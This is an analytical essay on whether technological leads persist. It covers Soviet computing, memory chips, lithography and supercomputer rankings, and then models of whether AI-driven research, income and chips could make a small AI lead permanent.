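The Soviet Union was behind in computing before it copied IBM, so the decision to copy can't be why it fell behind, though that is a common explanation. Its own Ural-10 appeared in 1965 and was comparable to IBM machines of 1960 and 1961. Japanese companies also adopted IBM's design, and they did well. Copying may still have stopped the Soviet Union from catching up, because a country can't start copying a finished product until the product exists, so it will always be late by at least the time that copying takes. Goodman found that the Soviet bloc needed as many years to imitate the System/360 as IBM had needed to create it.

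Central planning is a better explanation. Planners judged a computer factory mostly by how many processors it made, so its managers had little reason to supply good printers and disks, install the machines or repair them. Replacing a faulty part could take a year. Goodman cites a Soviet report that an agricultural institute in Uzbekistan kept its computer in a room without air conditioning, where it overheated and worked three hours a day instead of fifteen. Managers also avoided new products, since changing a production line could make them miss that year's quota.

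But the same Soviet system had built an atomic bomb, a single project with one customer. A computer industry needs thousands of customers who know what they want and can complain when they do not get it, and the government could not supervise them all. The government also put less effort into computing than into the bomb. According to Goodman, the Soviet military could have demanded the resources to narrow the gap in the 1950s and early 1960s, but had other priorities.

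Soviet factories were also bad at making components. The Ryad computers needed integrated circuits, which combine many transistors on one chip. Few were available before 1974, and the armed forces took the best of them. Low output then made it harder for the factories to improve. American chipmakers credited much of their progress to high volume, which let them quickly find the steps that were ruining chips. Companies outside the communist countries shipped more than 60 million microprocessors in 1983, and the CIA suspected that Soviet output was 100 to 1,000 times smaller.

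To preserve their lead, the United States and its allies agreed, through a committee called CoCom, on what they would not sell to communist countries. In 1971 the CIA reported that these rules, together with separate American ones, had so far denied the Soviet Union the means to mass-produce integrated circuits. In 1977 the American government blocked the sale of a Cyber 76, a computer that could perform up to 12 million operations a second. The most powerful Ryad design could perform 1.5 million, according to Time.

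Much technology got past the embargo. The Soviet Union secretly obtained IBM 360s in the 1960s, and later bought or smuggled in entire plants for making circuit boards. The National Academies' *High-Performance Computing* explains that computing was also hard to control because the newest technology became commonplace within a few years. The rules also hurt the countries that imposed them. In 1988 Goodman said European manufacturers had told him they bought Japanese components to avoid American paperwork, according to the press report *U.S. Shift Urged On Export Rules For Technology*.

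Even legal imports often failed to help. In December 1976 a Japanese company handed over a complete factory in Yerevan, Armenia, for making plated-wire memory, a type the company stopped producing that year. At its rated capacity, the factory should have made 180 million bits in its first 18 months, but it made fewer than 8 million. The CIA blamed the poor quality of Soviet metals, since the Japanese machines worked.

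East Germany is a rough test of these explanations. It had a planned economy and was under the same embargo, and it copied the System/360 more closely than the Soviet Union did, which took at least 7,000 person-years of work. Its Ryad model was the best of the series. It could run IBM's own operating system unaltered, and an American manufacturer that examined one found it highly reliable. East Germany had used Western chips alongside those from communist countries. So a country could build a good computer despite planning and copying, and access to good components probably mattered a great deal. But East Germany made only about 100 of these computers a year.

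An embargo alone would probably have delayed the Soviet computer industry by a few years, as the shortage of uranium delayed the bomb. The delay lasted longer because the Soviet Union could not make good substitutes for what it was denied, and often wasted what it got. No one knows whether the Soviet Union could have closed the lead by putting computing ahead of everything else, as it had the bomb, because it never did so before it broke up in 1991.

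### Memory chips and the machines that print them

American companies invented the dynamic memory chip, or DRAM, which holds the data a computer is working on. Intel sold the first successful one in 1970, and in the mid-1970s American companies had almost the whole market. Japanese companies overtook them in the early 1980s. Intel stopped making DRAM in 1985, and by the late 1980s Japanese companies had roughly four-fifths of world sales.

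The Japanese government had helped by paying for part of a joint research programme between 1976 and 1980, and Japanese companies could borrow cheaply to build factories. In 1980 Hewlett-Packard, a large American buyer, also reported that Japanese memory chips failed much less often than American ones. Makers brought out a new generation of DRAM with four times the capacity about every three years, and each generation needed new equipment, so newcomers had regular chances to get ahead.

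Japan's lead ended in the same way. Samsung of South Korea became the largest maker of DRAM in the early 1990s, and South Korea as a whole passed Japan later that decade. Elpida, the last big Japanese producer, went bankrupt in 2012.

Lithography machines print circuit patterns onto silicon with light. American companies led this business until Nikon and Canon of Japan overtook them in the 1980s. In 1984 two Dutch companies, Philips and ASM International, founded ASML, which had few customers at first but passed Nikon in sales in the early 2000s. It then committed to extreme ultraviolet light, which can print much finer patterns but took about two decades to make practical. Chipmakers began mass production with extreme ultraviolet machines in 2019.

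ASML is still the only company that sells these machines, and it receives more than four-fifths of all spending on lithography machines. Nikon and Canon gave up on the technique, and China, which cannot buy the machines, has had to make its advanced chips without them. Lithography therefore provides evidence for both sides. Two leading countries lost their places within about 20 years of each other, but no rival has matched ASML's best product in seven years. Nobody knows yet whether ASML's lead will last as long as the American lead over the Soviet Union.

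### The fastest computer in the world

The TOP500 list ranks supercomputers twice a year by how fast they solve a very large set of linear equations. It gives their speed in petaflop/s, and one petaflop/s is a thousand million million calculations a second. The table shows each time first place has moved to a different country since 2002.

| List | Country | Machine | Speed when it took first place (petaflop/s) |
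|---|---|---|---|
| June 2002 | Japan | Earth Simulator | 0.036 |
| November 2004 | United States | BlueGene/L | 0.071 |
| November 2010 | China | Tianhe-1A | 2.6 |
| June 2011 | Japan | K computer | 8.2 |
| June 2012 | United States | Sequoia | 16 |
| June 2013 | China | Tianhe-2 | 34 |
| June 2018 | United States | Summit | 122 |
| June 2020 | Japan | Fugaku | 416 |
| June 2022 | United States | Frontier | 1,102 |
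| June 2026 | China | LineShine | 2,198 |

The Earth Simulator was about five times as fast as the next machine when it appeared, but it lost first place two and a half years later. LineShine, in Shenzhen, was more than 20% faster than the American machine it displaced (TOP500, *June 2026*, 2026), and it was still in first place in November (TOP500, 2026). Early reports called it a wholly Chinese project, although its processors use an architecture from the British company Arm (Institute of Physics Belgrade, *TOP500 June 2026*, 2026).

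First place is a narrow achievement, though, because a government can win it by paying for one very large machine, even if its industry is behind in other ways. The list includes only machines whose owners submit results, and for several years Chinese centres mostly did not, so China may have had the fastest computer earlier than the list suggests. The order also depends on the test. On the main one, the American machine El Capitan was about four times as fast as Fugaku in late 2025. TOP500's *HPCG* (2025) shows it only 9% ahead on a second test, which depends more on moving data through memory. Associated Press' *Chinese supercomputer displaces US machines as world's fastest for first time* (2026) reports that LineShine runs entirely on conventional processors, without the graphics chips that AI developers commonly use.

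### What a list of past races can show

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* includes a table showing when each country first achieved six strategically important technologies: the atomic bomb, the hydrogen bomb, satellites, human spaceflight, intercontinental missiles and missiles that carry several separately aimed warheads. Bostrom used these races to judge how far ahead a leading AI project might be. In all six, the United States and the Soviet Union were the first two countries to succeed.

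In every case the second country also got the technology, between three weeks and five years after the first. The shortest lag was in human spaceflight. The first American went into space 23 days after Yuri Gagarin in 1961, although an American didn't orbit the Earth, as Gagarin had, until ten months after his flight. The first American satellite followed the first Soviet one by less than four months. The longest lag was in multiple warheads, which the Soviet Union had in 1975, about five years after the United States.

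Even if these six cases were a random sample of all technology races, finding no permanent lead among them would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of permanent leads as high as 39%. The cases are also not independent, because the same two superpowers ran all six races and each would spend almost any amount to match the other. Poorer or less determined followers have taken much longer. China put its first astronaut in orbit in 2003, 42 years after Gagarin, and Britain has never launched one on its own rocket.

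The table also records only when a country first did something, not whether it kept up afterward. By first dates alone, the Soviet Union closed Britain's lead in stored-program computers in 1951, when the MESM ran two years after its British predecessor. But the Soviet computer industry spent the next 40 years falling behind or staying behind.

These cases are also a biased sample. People remember races that had a visible winner, and an upset like Japan's in memory chips makes a better story than a lead nobody challenged. If no second country ever tried to compete in a technology, people probably wouldn't call it a race. We also don't know how long current leads, such as ASML's, will last. The cases show that large leads in computing have often closed and that one lasted for decades, but we can't use them to estimate how likely the next one is to last.

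### A lead that could lose its value

A quantum computer uses the physics of very small systems to do some calculations far faster than ordinary machines. A large enough one could break the public-key encryption that protects most internet traffic, but countries can protect themselves without building one. This limits the lasting advantage that some people expect the first country to build one to gain from reading its rivals' messages. In August 2024 NIST, the American standards agency, published three standards for encryption and digital signatures that run on ordinary computers and that no known quantum method can break. By late October 2025, more than half of the traffic from human users on the network of Cloudflare, a large internet company, had the new kind of encryption. Digital signatures and older equipment are changing more slowly, and NIST has proposed phasing out the vulnerable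 methods by 2035. A country that breaks the old encryption first could still read messages it had recorded earlier, and those of anyone who had not switched. Its lead in quantum computing could last without helping it read any other messages.

### Why one lead lasted

The companies that overtook a leader in chips or lithography bought the same materials and tools on the world market, sold to the same customers, and lost business if their products were worse. When a new generation of technology arrived, they could compete for it on nearly equal terms. Soviet factories had the designs, but problems at home kept them behind without American companies having to stop them. They lacked reliable suppliers and customers who could go elsewhere, and secrecy kept them from learning even from each other.

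A determined government can fund a supercomputer as a single project, just as it can an atomic bomb. The Soviet Union was good at such projects and quickly matched the West's first computers. It fell behind once the lead depended on making thousands of good machines every year and having people who could use them. A government can concentrate money and engineers on one machine much more easily than it can create an industry, so a lead in industry is likely to last longer than a lead in a single machine.

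## Could AI that speeds up AI research make a small lead permanent?

In the races described so far, the leader's invention did little of the work of making the next one. Unlike an atomic bomb, an AI system may eventually be able to design a better AI system, and some people think this would turn even a lead of a few months into a permanent one.

### From Good's machine to a race between rivals

The mathematician I. J. Good coined the term "intelligence explosion" in 1965, according to Cunningham's *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). Good reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity could design better machines than people can. The machines it designed could then design even better ones, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

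Good compared machines with people, and others later applied his idea to rival developers. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) lays out their reasoning. They argue that once AI systems can do most or all of AI research, the number and talent of human researchers will no longer limit progress. If chips or energy become the limit, AI systems will help with that too, for example by designing faster chips. On this view, a developer's speed then depends only on how good its best AI is at research, so the developer with the best AI improves it fastest and its lead can only grow.

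Amadori and colleagues also collect statements from people who take this argument seriously. In a pitch deck that TechCrunch reported on, Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that in a rapid intelligence explosion a lead of only months could be decisive, because AI might go from roughly human level to far beyond it in that time. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who criticises the rhetoric of an AI race, still thinks it plausible that AI will at some point let the leader keep its advantage indefinitely.

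The last step of the argument is the weakest. A leader whose AI speeds up its research will move faster than before, but a rival a few months behind will soon have equally good AI and may speed up just as much. *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* raises the related objection that self-improvement produces a single winner only if it is the fastest route to progress. A developer that borrowed ideas from ten others might outpace one that relied on its own AI.

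### What the loop does to a six-month lead

Whether the gap grows depends on how strongly better AI speeds up research. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, starts with an equation that economists often use:

dA/dt = kAʳ

Here A is the capability of the AI, dA/dt is the speed at which it rises, and k is a constant that covers everything else. The exponent r measures the strength of the feedback. If r is 1, doubling capability doubles the speed of progress, and growth is exponential. If r is below 1, doubling capability less than doubles the speed, so the growth rate falls. If r is above 1, the growth rate keeps rising, and the equation gives infinite capability at a finite date, which mathematicians call a singularity.

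One economic model shows where r might come from. Suppose AI systems do all the research, on a fixed number of chips, and work on making themselves cheaper to run. Then r = 1 + λ − β, where λ is at most 1 and is lower if researchers working at the same time duplicate each other's work, and β is higher if new ideas quickly become harder to find. Growth accelerates only if λ is larger than β. The common objection that AI research will hit diminishing returns therefore amounts to a claim that β is larger. This objection has some support, since steady progress in industries from agriculture to semiconductors has required ever more research effort (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*).

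The table applies Ord's equation to two developers who follow the same curve six months apart. In each case the leader's capability is now rising at 100% a year.

| Feedback | Gap now | After 6 months | After 11 months | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r = ½ (fizzles) | 1.8 times | 1.6 times | 1.5 times | 1.2 times |
| r = 1 (exponential) | 1.6 times | 1.6 times | 1.6 times | 1.6 times |
| r = 2 (accelerates) | 1.5 times | 2 times | 7 times | The equation breaks down after 12 months |

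So a gap can only grow if r is above 1. Even then, the calendar lag stays at six months unless the follower also has fewer resources. With r at 2 and half the leader's k, the follower reaches its own singularity two years after the leader.

Nobody expects capability to become infinite, and if it has a ceiling, the follower can eventually catch up unless the leader uses its lead to stop it. Suppose r is 2 and progress stops at a thousand times the leader's present level. The leader reaches that ceiling after almost a year, when it is about 500 times as capable as the follower. It remains more than a hundred times as capable for nearly five months, and then the follower catches up in about five weeks.

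The follower might not reach the same ceiling, though. Ord lists several limits that could end an intelligence explosion, including the laws of physics, the type of chip, the type of algorithm and the available training data. The laws of physics would limit both developers equally, but a leader with better chips or more data might level off higher and stay ahead until the follower got them too.

### How short a cycle can get

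Ord's equation treats progress as continuous, but each generation of AI takes time to build. Ord calls this the generation time and shows that whether a singularity is possible depends on it. In an old example by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, AI researchers take two years to double the speed of computers. They then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The total never exceeds four years, so speed becomes infinite by then. Ord proves that a singularity requires generation times to shrink fast enough that infinitely many of them add up to a finite period, and the gains to add up to infinity. If every generation takes at least a week, there is no singularity, however large the gains.

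Ord thinks generation times probably can't shrink towards zero. Developers can revise the software around a model in seconds, but better ways to train one take months, and a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing machines could take decades.

However, a leader can pull away without a singularity. Suppose each generation takes six months and increases capability by the square of its current level. Starting from 1, the leader's capability rises to 2, 6, 42 and then 1,806. Its lead over a follower one generation behind grows from 2 times the follower's capability to 3, 7 and then 43 times.

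Ord finds it plausible that an intelligence explosion would go through phases. Progress would be exponential while people do the research, then accelerate as AI takes over and the time between generations falls. Once that time can't fall further, progress would settle into a much faster exponential before finally levelling off. If two developers followed the same path, the gap between them would widen, hold steady and then close.

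The gap could widen greatly even if research does not keep accelerating. Suppose capability doubles every seven months at human speed, and a developer that automates its research progresses ten times as fast. If the leader automates six months before the follower, it makes five years of progress in that time. The gap in capability grows from 1.8 times to about 380 times, then stays there because both developers are now moving at the same speed.

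How much such a gap matters depends on what the number measures. Ord points out that some measures of capability can go to infinity while others hardly move. If the leader's system makes one mistake in 10,000 steps and the follower's makes one in 100, the leader's error rate is a hundred times lower, but its accuracy is only about one percentage point higher. Few users would notice the difference in a chat, but in a thousand-step project where any mistake causes failure, the leader's system would succeed about nine times in ten and the follower's almost never.

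### When rivals' improvements feed each other

So far each developer has relied only on its own AI. In practice improvements also spread between rivals. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, models this with a number that works like the reproduction number of a disease:

R = χa/σ

The gain, a, is how much an improvement in AI's research ability raises the productivity of later research. Only a fraction of this gain, χ, remains after testing, review and installation in the next system. The hardness, σ, is how quickly further progress becomes more difficult. If R is above 1, each improvement leads to a larger one in the next development cycle. If R is below 1, the effects fade, although they still add to progress.

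In Burtsev's simplest model, spending more on staff and chips speeds up progress without changing R, and there is a limit to how fast it can make the loop. If R is 1.5 and a cycle takes six months, a small advantage can grow by at most half every six months, however much the developer spends. Research also gets harder near a ceiling, so R eventually falls below 1 again unless a breakthrough raises the ceiling.

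For several developers, Burtsev replaces R with a matrix, a grid of numbers. The diagonal holds each developer's own R, and the other entries show how much one developer gains from another's improvements. The loop takes off for the whole network if the matrix's spectral radius is above 1. The spectral radius is roughly the factor by which the fastest-growing combination of improvements multiplies. It can be above 1 even if every developer's own R is below 1.

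Suppose two equal laboratories each have an R of 0.8 and each gain 0.3 from the other. An improvement that both have produces 1.1 times as much improvement in the next round (0.8 + 0.3), so AI research accelerates. But the difference between the laboratories is multiplied by 0.5 (0.8 − 0.3), so it shrinks. The gap grows only if each laboratory's own R exceeds 1 by more than the amount it gains from its rival. Secrecy therefore helps a leader stay ahead, though it may slow down everyone, including the leader.

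Burtsev illustrates this with three imaginary networks. He measures the time until some developer first reaches AGI (AI with broadly human-level competence) and then superintelligence.

| Network | Own R of each developer | Exchange | Research effort | Delay before gains return | Years to AGI | Years to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed laboratories | 1 for the leader, below 1 for the others | Weak | 1.0 | 0.3 years | 10.4 | 16.5 |
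| Open ecosystem | Below 1 for all | Strong | 0.8 | 0.5 years | 9.8 | 12.6 |
| Global competition | Below 1 for all | Uneven | 1.2 | 1 year | 9.0 | 13.4 |

The gap between the closed laboratories gradually widens, but they are also the slowest to reach superintelligence. The open ecosystem gets there first, with the least research effort. Burtsev chose the numbers to show different mechanisms, and nobody has measured them, so these dates are not forecasts. He could have made the closed laboratories win by giving the leader a higher R. The condition for take-off doesn't depend on those choices, and it undermines the assumption that an intelligence explosion must begin inside one company.

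The strength of the feedback also determines how much a six-month lead matters. In Burtsev's fastest scenario for a single developer, AGI and superintelligence are less than half a year apart, so a follower six months behind on the same path would reach AGI just after the leader reached superintelligence. With weak feedback, the two milestones are 53 years apart, and a six-month lead would hardly matter.

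### Is the loop already running?

Much of the evidence comes from Anthropic's reports on itself. In September, the company said Claude "led" 26% of its AI R&D work, up from under 1% in February (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. Leading still meant working under human supervision, and *Claude Rated "Lead" for 26% of Anthropic R&D Work; None Fully Autonomous* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Claude did none of the work entirely alone. Anthropic also says that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but is much worse at choosing goals.

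AI can do a rising share of the research without making progress faster. In September Anthropic reported that it had found no sustained twofold acceleration. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI systems, then made its own estimate with access to Anthropic's staff and internal data. It published the result in November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*, METR found that progress had been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI in research, though it was very unsure of that share. It did not think growth in computing power explained the change.

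This is better evidence than Anthropic's own figures, but it has serious weaknesses. The index behind the estimate covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate real improvement, and progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Readers also can't check the work, because METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the removal in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details were commercially sensitive and might give others a roadmap for going faster. If he is right about the roadmap, Anthropic knows something about speeding up research that some rivals don't, which a leader would need to pull away.

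Researchers' own impressions are a poor guide to how much AI speeds up their work. In informal Slack polls in October, some Anthropic employees said the newest model let them work up to 12 times as fast, while METR's estimate for the whole company was about two times. METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey in an earlier risk report, citing the survey's sample size and the framing of its questions.

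Even if AI doubles the pace of research, the loop may not sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate how close it is to doing so, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They estimate that making algorithms 2.7 times as efficient adds about 6.5 points to a model's score. In recent years research effort and algorithmic efficiency have grown at about the same rate, so for the loop to sustain itself, those 6.5 points would have to make research about 2.7 times as productive, or roughly 15% more productive per point.

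Cunningham and colleagues then compared Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 and scored 16 points lower. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's staff later estimated a fourfold speed-up. Cunningham and colleagues think this is very likely too high, but even a fourfold speed-up would be only about 9% per point. They add that the effect seems to be rising, so the loop might cross the threshold soon.

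A loop below the threshold still speeds up progress. At 9% against a threshold of 15%, each improvement leads to another 0.6 times as large, and the series adds up to 1/(1 − 0.6), or 2.5 times the original improvement. A developer could therefore go two and a half times as fast without any self-sustaining acceleration. METR's figure of 1.9 fits such a loop well. A rival who got equally good tools six months later would speed up by the same amount, so the gap between them would stop widening after six months.

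Better measurements might not settle whether an explosion will occur. Ord shows that observing growth over a limited period can't confirm an explosion or rule one out without strong assumptions about the form of the equation, because the feedback may weaken or strengthen later. Near the threshold, a small error in measuring the feedback also greatly changes the forecast.

### Waiting for people and experiments

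If AI speeds up only part of research, the rest limits how fast the whole can go. Suppose AI does nine-tenths of the work instantly and people do the remaining tenth at their old speed. The whole process then goes ten times as fast, and improving the AI can't raise that until it takes over some of the last tenth. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that it already applies at Anthropic, where Claude writes code faster than people can review it.

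AI may also improve some parts of its own design much more than others. If a model needs two processes that cost the same to run, making one of them free only doubles the model's efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues expect this to produce growth spurts, in which progress accelerates until the less improved parts hold it back. The leader would pull ahead during its spurt, and the follower could catch up when it had the same spurt later.

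Compute may be a harder limit to overcome than the number of researchers. To test a new way of training AI, researchers usually have to train a model with it, and in 2024 about 90% of the compute OpenAI used for research and development went to experiments and other training outside the final runs. A million AI researchers could choose better experiments than a thousand people can, but they couldn't run more of them on the same chips. How much this matters depends on whether better researchers can make do with fewer or smaller experiments. One attempt to estimate this from AI companies' spending was inconclusive.

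Better algorithms may also need more chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite research showing that past algorithmic improvements helped large models much more than small ones. In the extreme case, a new algorithm would be of limited use until the developer had enough chips to train a much larger model. But developers may have found these algorithms because they were building large models. If chips were scarce, they might look for and find ones that work well in small models.

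Two of the researchers who wrote the paper said in a note for METR (2026) that they did not find the evidence for any of these bottlenecks overwhelming and could not rule out a long, rapid acceleration. The Decoder reports that Anthropic thinks a stall is unlikely because its progress shows no sign of flattening. That is weak evidence, since growth towards a ceiling looks exponential until the ceiling is fairly close.

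If compute turns out to be the main limit, being first to automate research matters less than having more chips. A developer six months ahead in algorithms, but with half its rival's chips, could lose its lead no matter how good its AI researchers were.

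## Could a lead compound through income, chips and deployment?

A leader that runs short of chips can buy more with the money its AI earns. More chips let it run more AI for paying customers, which brings in money for still more chips. It may also learn from this use how to improve its AI. This loop could widen a lead even if AI never does much to speed up its own development.

A follower can keep up for a while by spending a larger share of its income. If the leader is twice as rich and spends 2% of its income on chips, the follower can match it by spending 4%. But if the leader spends 10%, its chip spending exceeds the follower's entire income once it is more than ten times as rich. RAND calculates that at that rate, a leader a hundred times as rich spends as much on hardware in one year as the follower produces in ten.

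According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), the United States has so far gained no lasting lead over China in AI capability, despite having about ten times as much AI computing infrastructure and attracting $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024, against China's $9.3 billion. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) gives one reason why a big spender's advantage might fade. It describes a comparison between models whose training budgets grow exponentially and "meek" models whose budgets stay constant but which still benefit from cheaper chips and better algorithms. On any measure with a maximum, such as the share of test questions answered correctly, the model with the growing budget gets near the maximum first, and the meek model ends up close behind.

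Income has no such maximum, though. A country could match its rival's models and still earn much less from AI because it has fewer chips to run them on. The companion essay to the RAND report adds that this could favour China, which has shown it can build infrastructure and deploy technology on a large scale without the best models.

### Three gaps that feed one another

RAND models two blocs, a leader and a follower, and tracks three gaps between them: the quality of their AI (x), how widely their economies use it (z) and how much hardware they have to run it (h). Each gap is the natural logarithm of a ratio, so 0 means that the two are equal and 0.69 means that the leader has twice as much. With simpler letters for some of the constants, the gaps change as follows once the leader's initial head start is over:

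dx/dt = ax + βz

dz/dt = bz + ρx

dh/dt = ch + μy

The constants a, b and c describe how each gap affects its own growth. A negative value means that the gap shrinks if nothing else widens it, for example because the follower copies the leader. β is how much a country learns from using AI, ρ is how much improving AI increases its use, and μ is how strongly the income gap, y, raises the leader's investment in hardware. If investment responds quickly to productivity, y is x + z. When chips are scarce, a country can't learn or earn from AI that it has no hardware to run, so h replaces z in the first equation and in the formula for income, and an extra term slows the growth of z.

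Because the gaps are logarithms, these equations can produce very fast changes. If a is −0.14 and nothing else feeds the gap, the logarithm halves every five years, so a fourfold lead in quality shrinks to twofold after five years and 1.4-fold after ten. If a is 0.5, the logarithm doubles about every 17 months, which squares the ratio each time. A 1.5-fold lead then grows to 2.3-fold, 5-fold, 26-fold, and more than 600-fold after five and a half years.

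RAND identifies three pathways by which the gaps can keep growing.

| Pathway | What widens the gap | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence explosion | Better AI speeds up AI research | a > 0 |
| Development flywheel | Using AI produces data that improves it, and better AI gets more use | βρ > ab, with a and b negative |
| Hardware moat | AI income pays for chips, which allow more use and more learning | βμ > a(c + μ), with a and c negative |

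The last two conditions show how a lead can grow even though each gap would shrink on its own. The left side of the flywheel condition is the strength of the loop between use and quality, and the right side is how strongly other forces erode the two gaps. The hardware moat condition is similar, but its loop runs through income and chips.

Scarce chips make it much harder for a lead to widen. With the other constants at the middle of the ranges RAND uses for a lead that would otherwise shrink, β must exceed about 0.07 to keep the flywheel going and about 0.53 to sustain a hardware moat. Nobody has measured β or ρ for AI of this kind, so RAND let each range from 0 to 1.

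### What the 4,000 runs found

RAND simulated 20 years for each of 4,000 random sets of constants. The leader began with an advantage in all three areas that lasted between 3 and 24 months and then faded. Capital adjusted quickly to productivity in half the runs and slowly in the other half. RAND assumed that AI could replace human workers at every task and that each unit of AI was between 1 and 16 times as productive as a person. The upper figure allows for an AI that works all 168 hours of the week instead of 40 and is up to four times as efficient.

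The table shows the share of runs in which the gap was bound to close eventually, and the share in which the leader became a hundred times as rich as the follower within 20 years. Reaching that ratio requires the leader's economy to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower's.

| Head start | Gap closes (fast capital) | Hundredfold gap (fast capital) | Gap closes (slow capital) | Hundredfold gap (slow capital) |
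|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20% | 46% | 24% | 39% |
| 6 months | 20% | 53% | 22% | 45% |
| 12 months | 21% | 57% | 20% | 46% |
| 24 months | 22% | 62% | 20% | 58% |

A longer head start made an extreme gap more likely, but it hardly changed how often the gap closed. In equations of this kind, the constants determine whether a gap grows or shrinks, and the head start affects only its size. In the remaining runs, the gap was growing but had not reached a hundredfold, and the leader was on average only about 30% richer after 20 years. A country could therefore fall behind for two decades with little sign of it in its national income.

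Of the 2,024 runs that reached the hundredfold gap, 1,942 (96%) included an intelligence explosion. Another 80 reached it through the hardware moat. Only two did so through the flywheel, because a leader whose use of AI grows quickly tends to run out of chips. RAND's companion essay gives a median time of about 10 years with an intelligence explosion and about 14.5 years through accumulation alone. The fastest runs with an explosion took three years. Both medians exclude runs that would have needed more than 20 years.

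The share of runs that reached the threshold depends heavily on the values RAND chose for a, and it is not the probability that this will happen. RAND drew the values evenly between −0.30 and 0.50, so about five in eight were positive, and with a positive a the lead always grows in this model. About 2,500 runs therefore had an intelligence explosion, and nearly four in five of those reached the hundredfold gap, compared with about 5% of the roughly 1,500 runs without one. The 5% is the more relevant figure for anyone who doubts that AI research will feed on itself, though it also depends on guesses about β and ρ.

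The upper limit for a is also doubtful. RAND started from an estimate that automating AI research would make software progress about four times as fast, then assumed "for simplicity" that half of this progress affects the quality of AI and that the leader keeps a quarter of the speed-up. This gives a speed at which the gap opens, about 0.5 a year on the logarithmic scale. But the equations multiply a by the existing gap, so once the leader is more than 2.7 times ahead, the gap opens faster than the estimate implies.

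RAND does not present the results as calibrated forecasts. The model leaves out trade in goods and alliances, and assumes that AI does what its operators want and that the follower's ability to catch up does not improve as the gap widens, although a follower that is far behind has more to copy. RAND acknowledges that changing this last assumption could turn endless divergence into a very large but finite gap. On the report's opening page, RAND calls falling behind "essentially permanent" once the feedback takes hold, but in the conclusion it says the outcome does not have to be permanent. The conclusion fits the model better, because the model's constants could change.

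### How much the follower could do about it

RAND also tested two responses that the follower begins once the leader is five times as rich. "Full-stack denial" slows the leader's research and restricts its hardware. "Ecosystem containment" keeps the leader's AI out of other countries' markets, for example through technical standards and rules on government purchases. The table shows how often weak and strong versions of each response prevented a hundredfold gap within 20 years. The strong versions changed the constants three times as much as the weak ones.

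| Strength | Denial, intelligence explosion | Containment, intelligence explosion | Denial, accumulation | Containment, accumulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 3% | 0.3% | 30% | 10% |
| Medium | 6% | 0.6% | 67.5% | 14.5% |
| Strong | 11.5% | 0.8% | 93% | 19% |

Where strong denial failed to prevent the gap, it delayed it by an average of 1.3 years with an intelligence explosion and 6.9 years without one. Acting earlier helped most in the cases with an intelligence explosion. In those cases, strong denial worked about a quarter of the time if the follower acted at the smallest gaps and 11.5% of the time if it acted at a fivefold gap, and the success rate kept falling as the gap widened.

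RAND concludes that timing matters more than force. This fits the runs with an intelligence explosion better than the others. In the accumulation runs, strong denial worked about equally well at a range of early starting points, while strengthening denial from weak to strong at the fivefold gap raised its success rate from 30% to 93%. There were only about 80 of these runs, so the percentages are imprecise.

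The tested responses did poorly against an intelligence explosion partly because they were weak. Even strong denial lowered a by only 0.06, when a could be as high as 0.5, so AI research remained self-reinforcing in most of these runs. In practice, a follower might not achieve even that reduction. RAND does not model what denial would cost, or explain how a country with a fifth of its rival's income could restrict that rival's supply of chips.

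### How a bigger economy could pull away

The economy as a whole might also grow in a way that favours whoever is ahead. Tom Davidson, a researcher on the economics of AI, makes this argument in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), which he describes as speculative. Rich economies have grown at a roughly constant rate. Davidson thinks a country's growth rate may instead keep rising once AI and robots can do all work, because the country could use its output to build more of them, which would produce still more output.

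History provides some support for this. Davidson's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021) reports that world output grew faster and faster over the last 10,000 years. For most of that time, higher output increased the supply of labour as well as capital and technology. It stopped increasing the supply of labour when people in richer countries began to have fewer children, and growth at the frontier has been steady for about 150 years. Robots could allow higher output to increase the supply of labour again.

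Davidson illustrates accelerating growth with this equation:

Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t)

Y₀ is a country's output at the start, t is time in years and k is a constant. The growth rate is k times current output, so a country with twice the output has twice the growth rate. This is Ord's equation for AI capability with r equal to 2, applied to a whole economy. Suppose k is 0.01 and the two countries start with outputs of 1 and 0.8.

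| Year | Leader's output | Follower's output | Ratio | Ratio if both grew at the same exponential rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 50 | 2 | 1.33 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| 90 | 10 | 2.86 | 3.5 | 1.25 |
| 99 | 100 | 3.85 | 26 | 1.25 |

The gap barely changes for the first 50 years. By year 90, the leader is growing at 10% a year and the follower at just under 3%. By year 99, the rates are 100% and about 4%. The equation breaks down in year 100.

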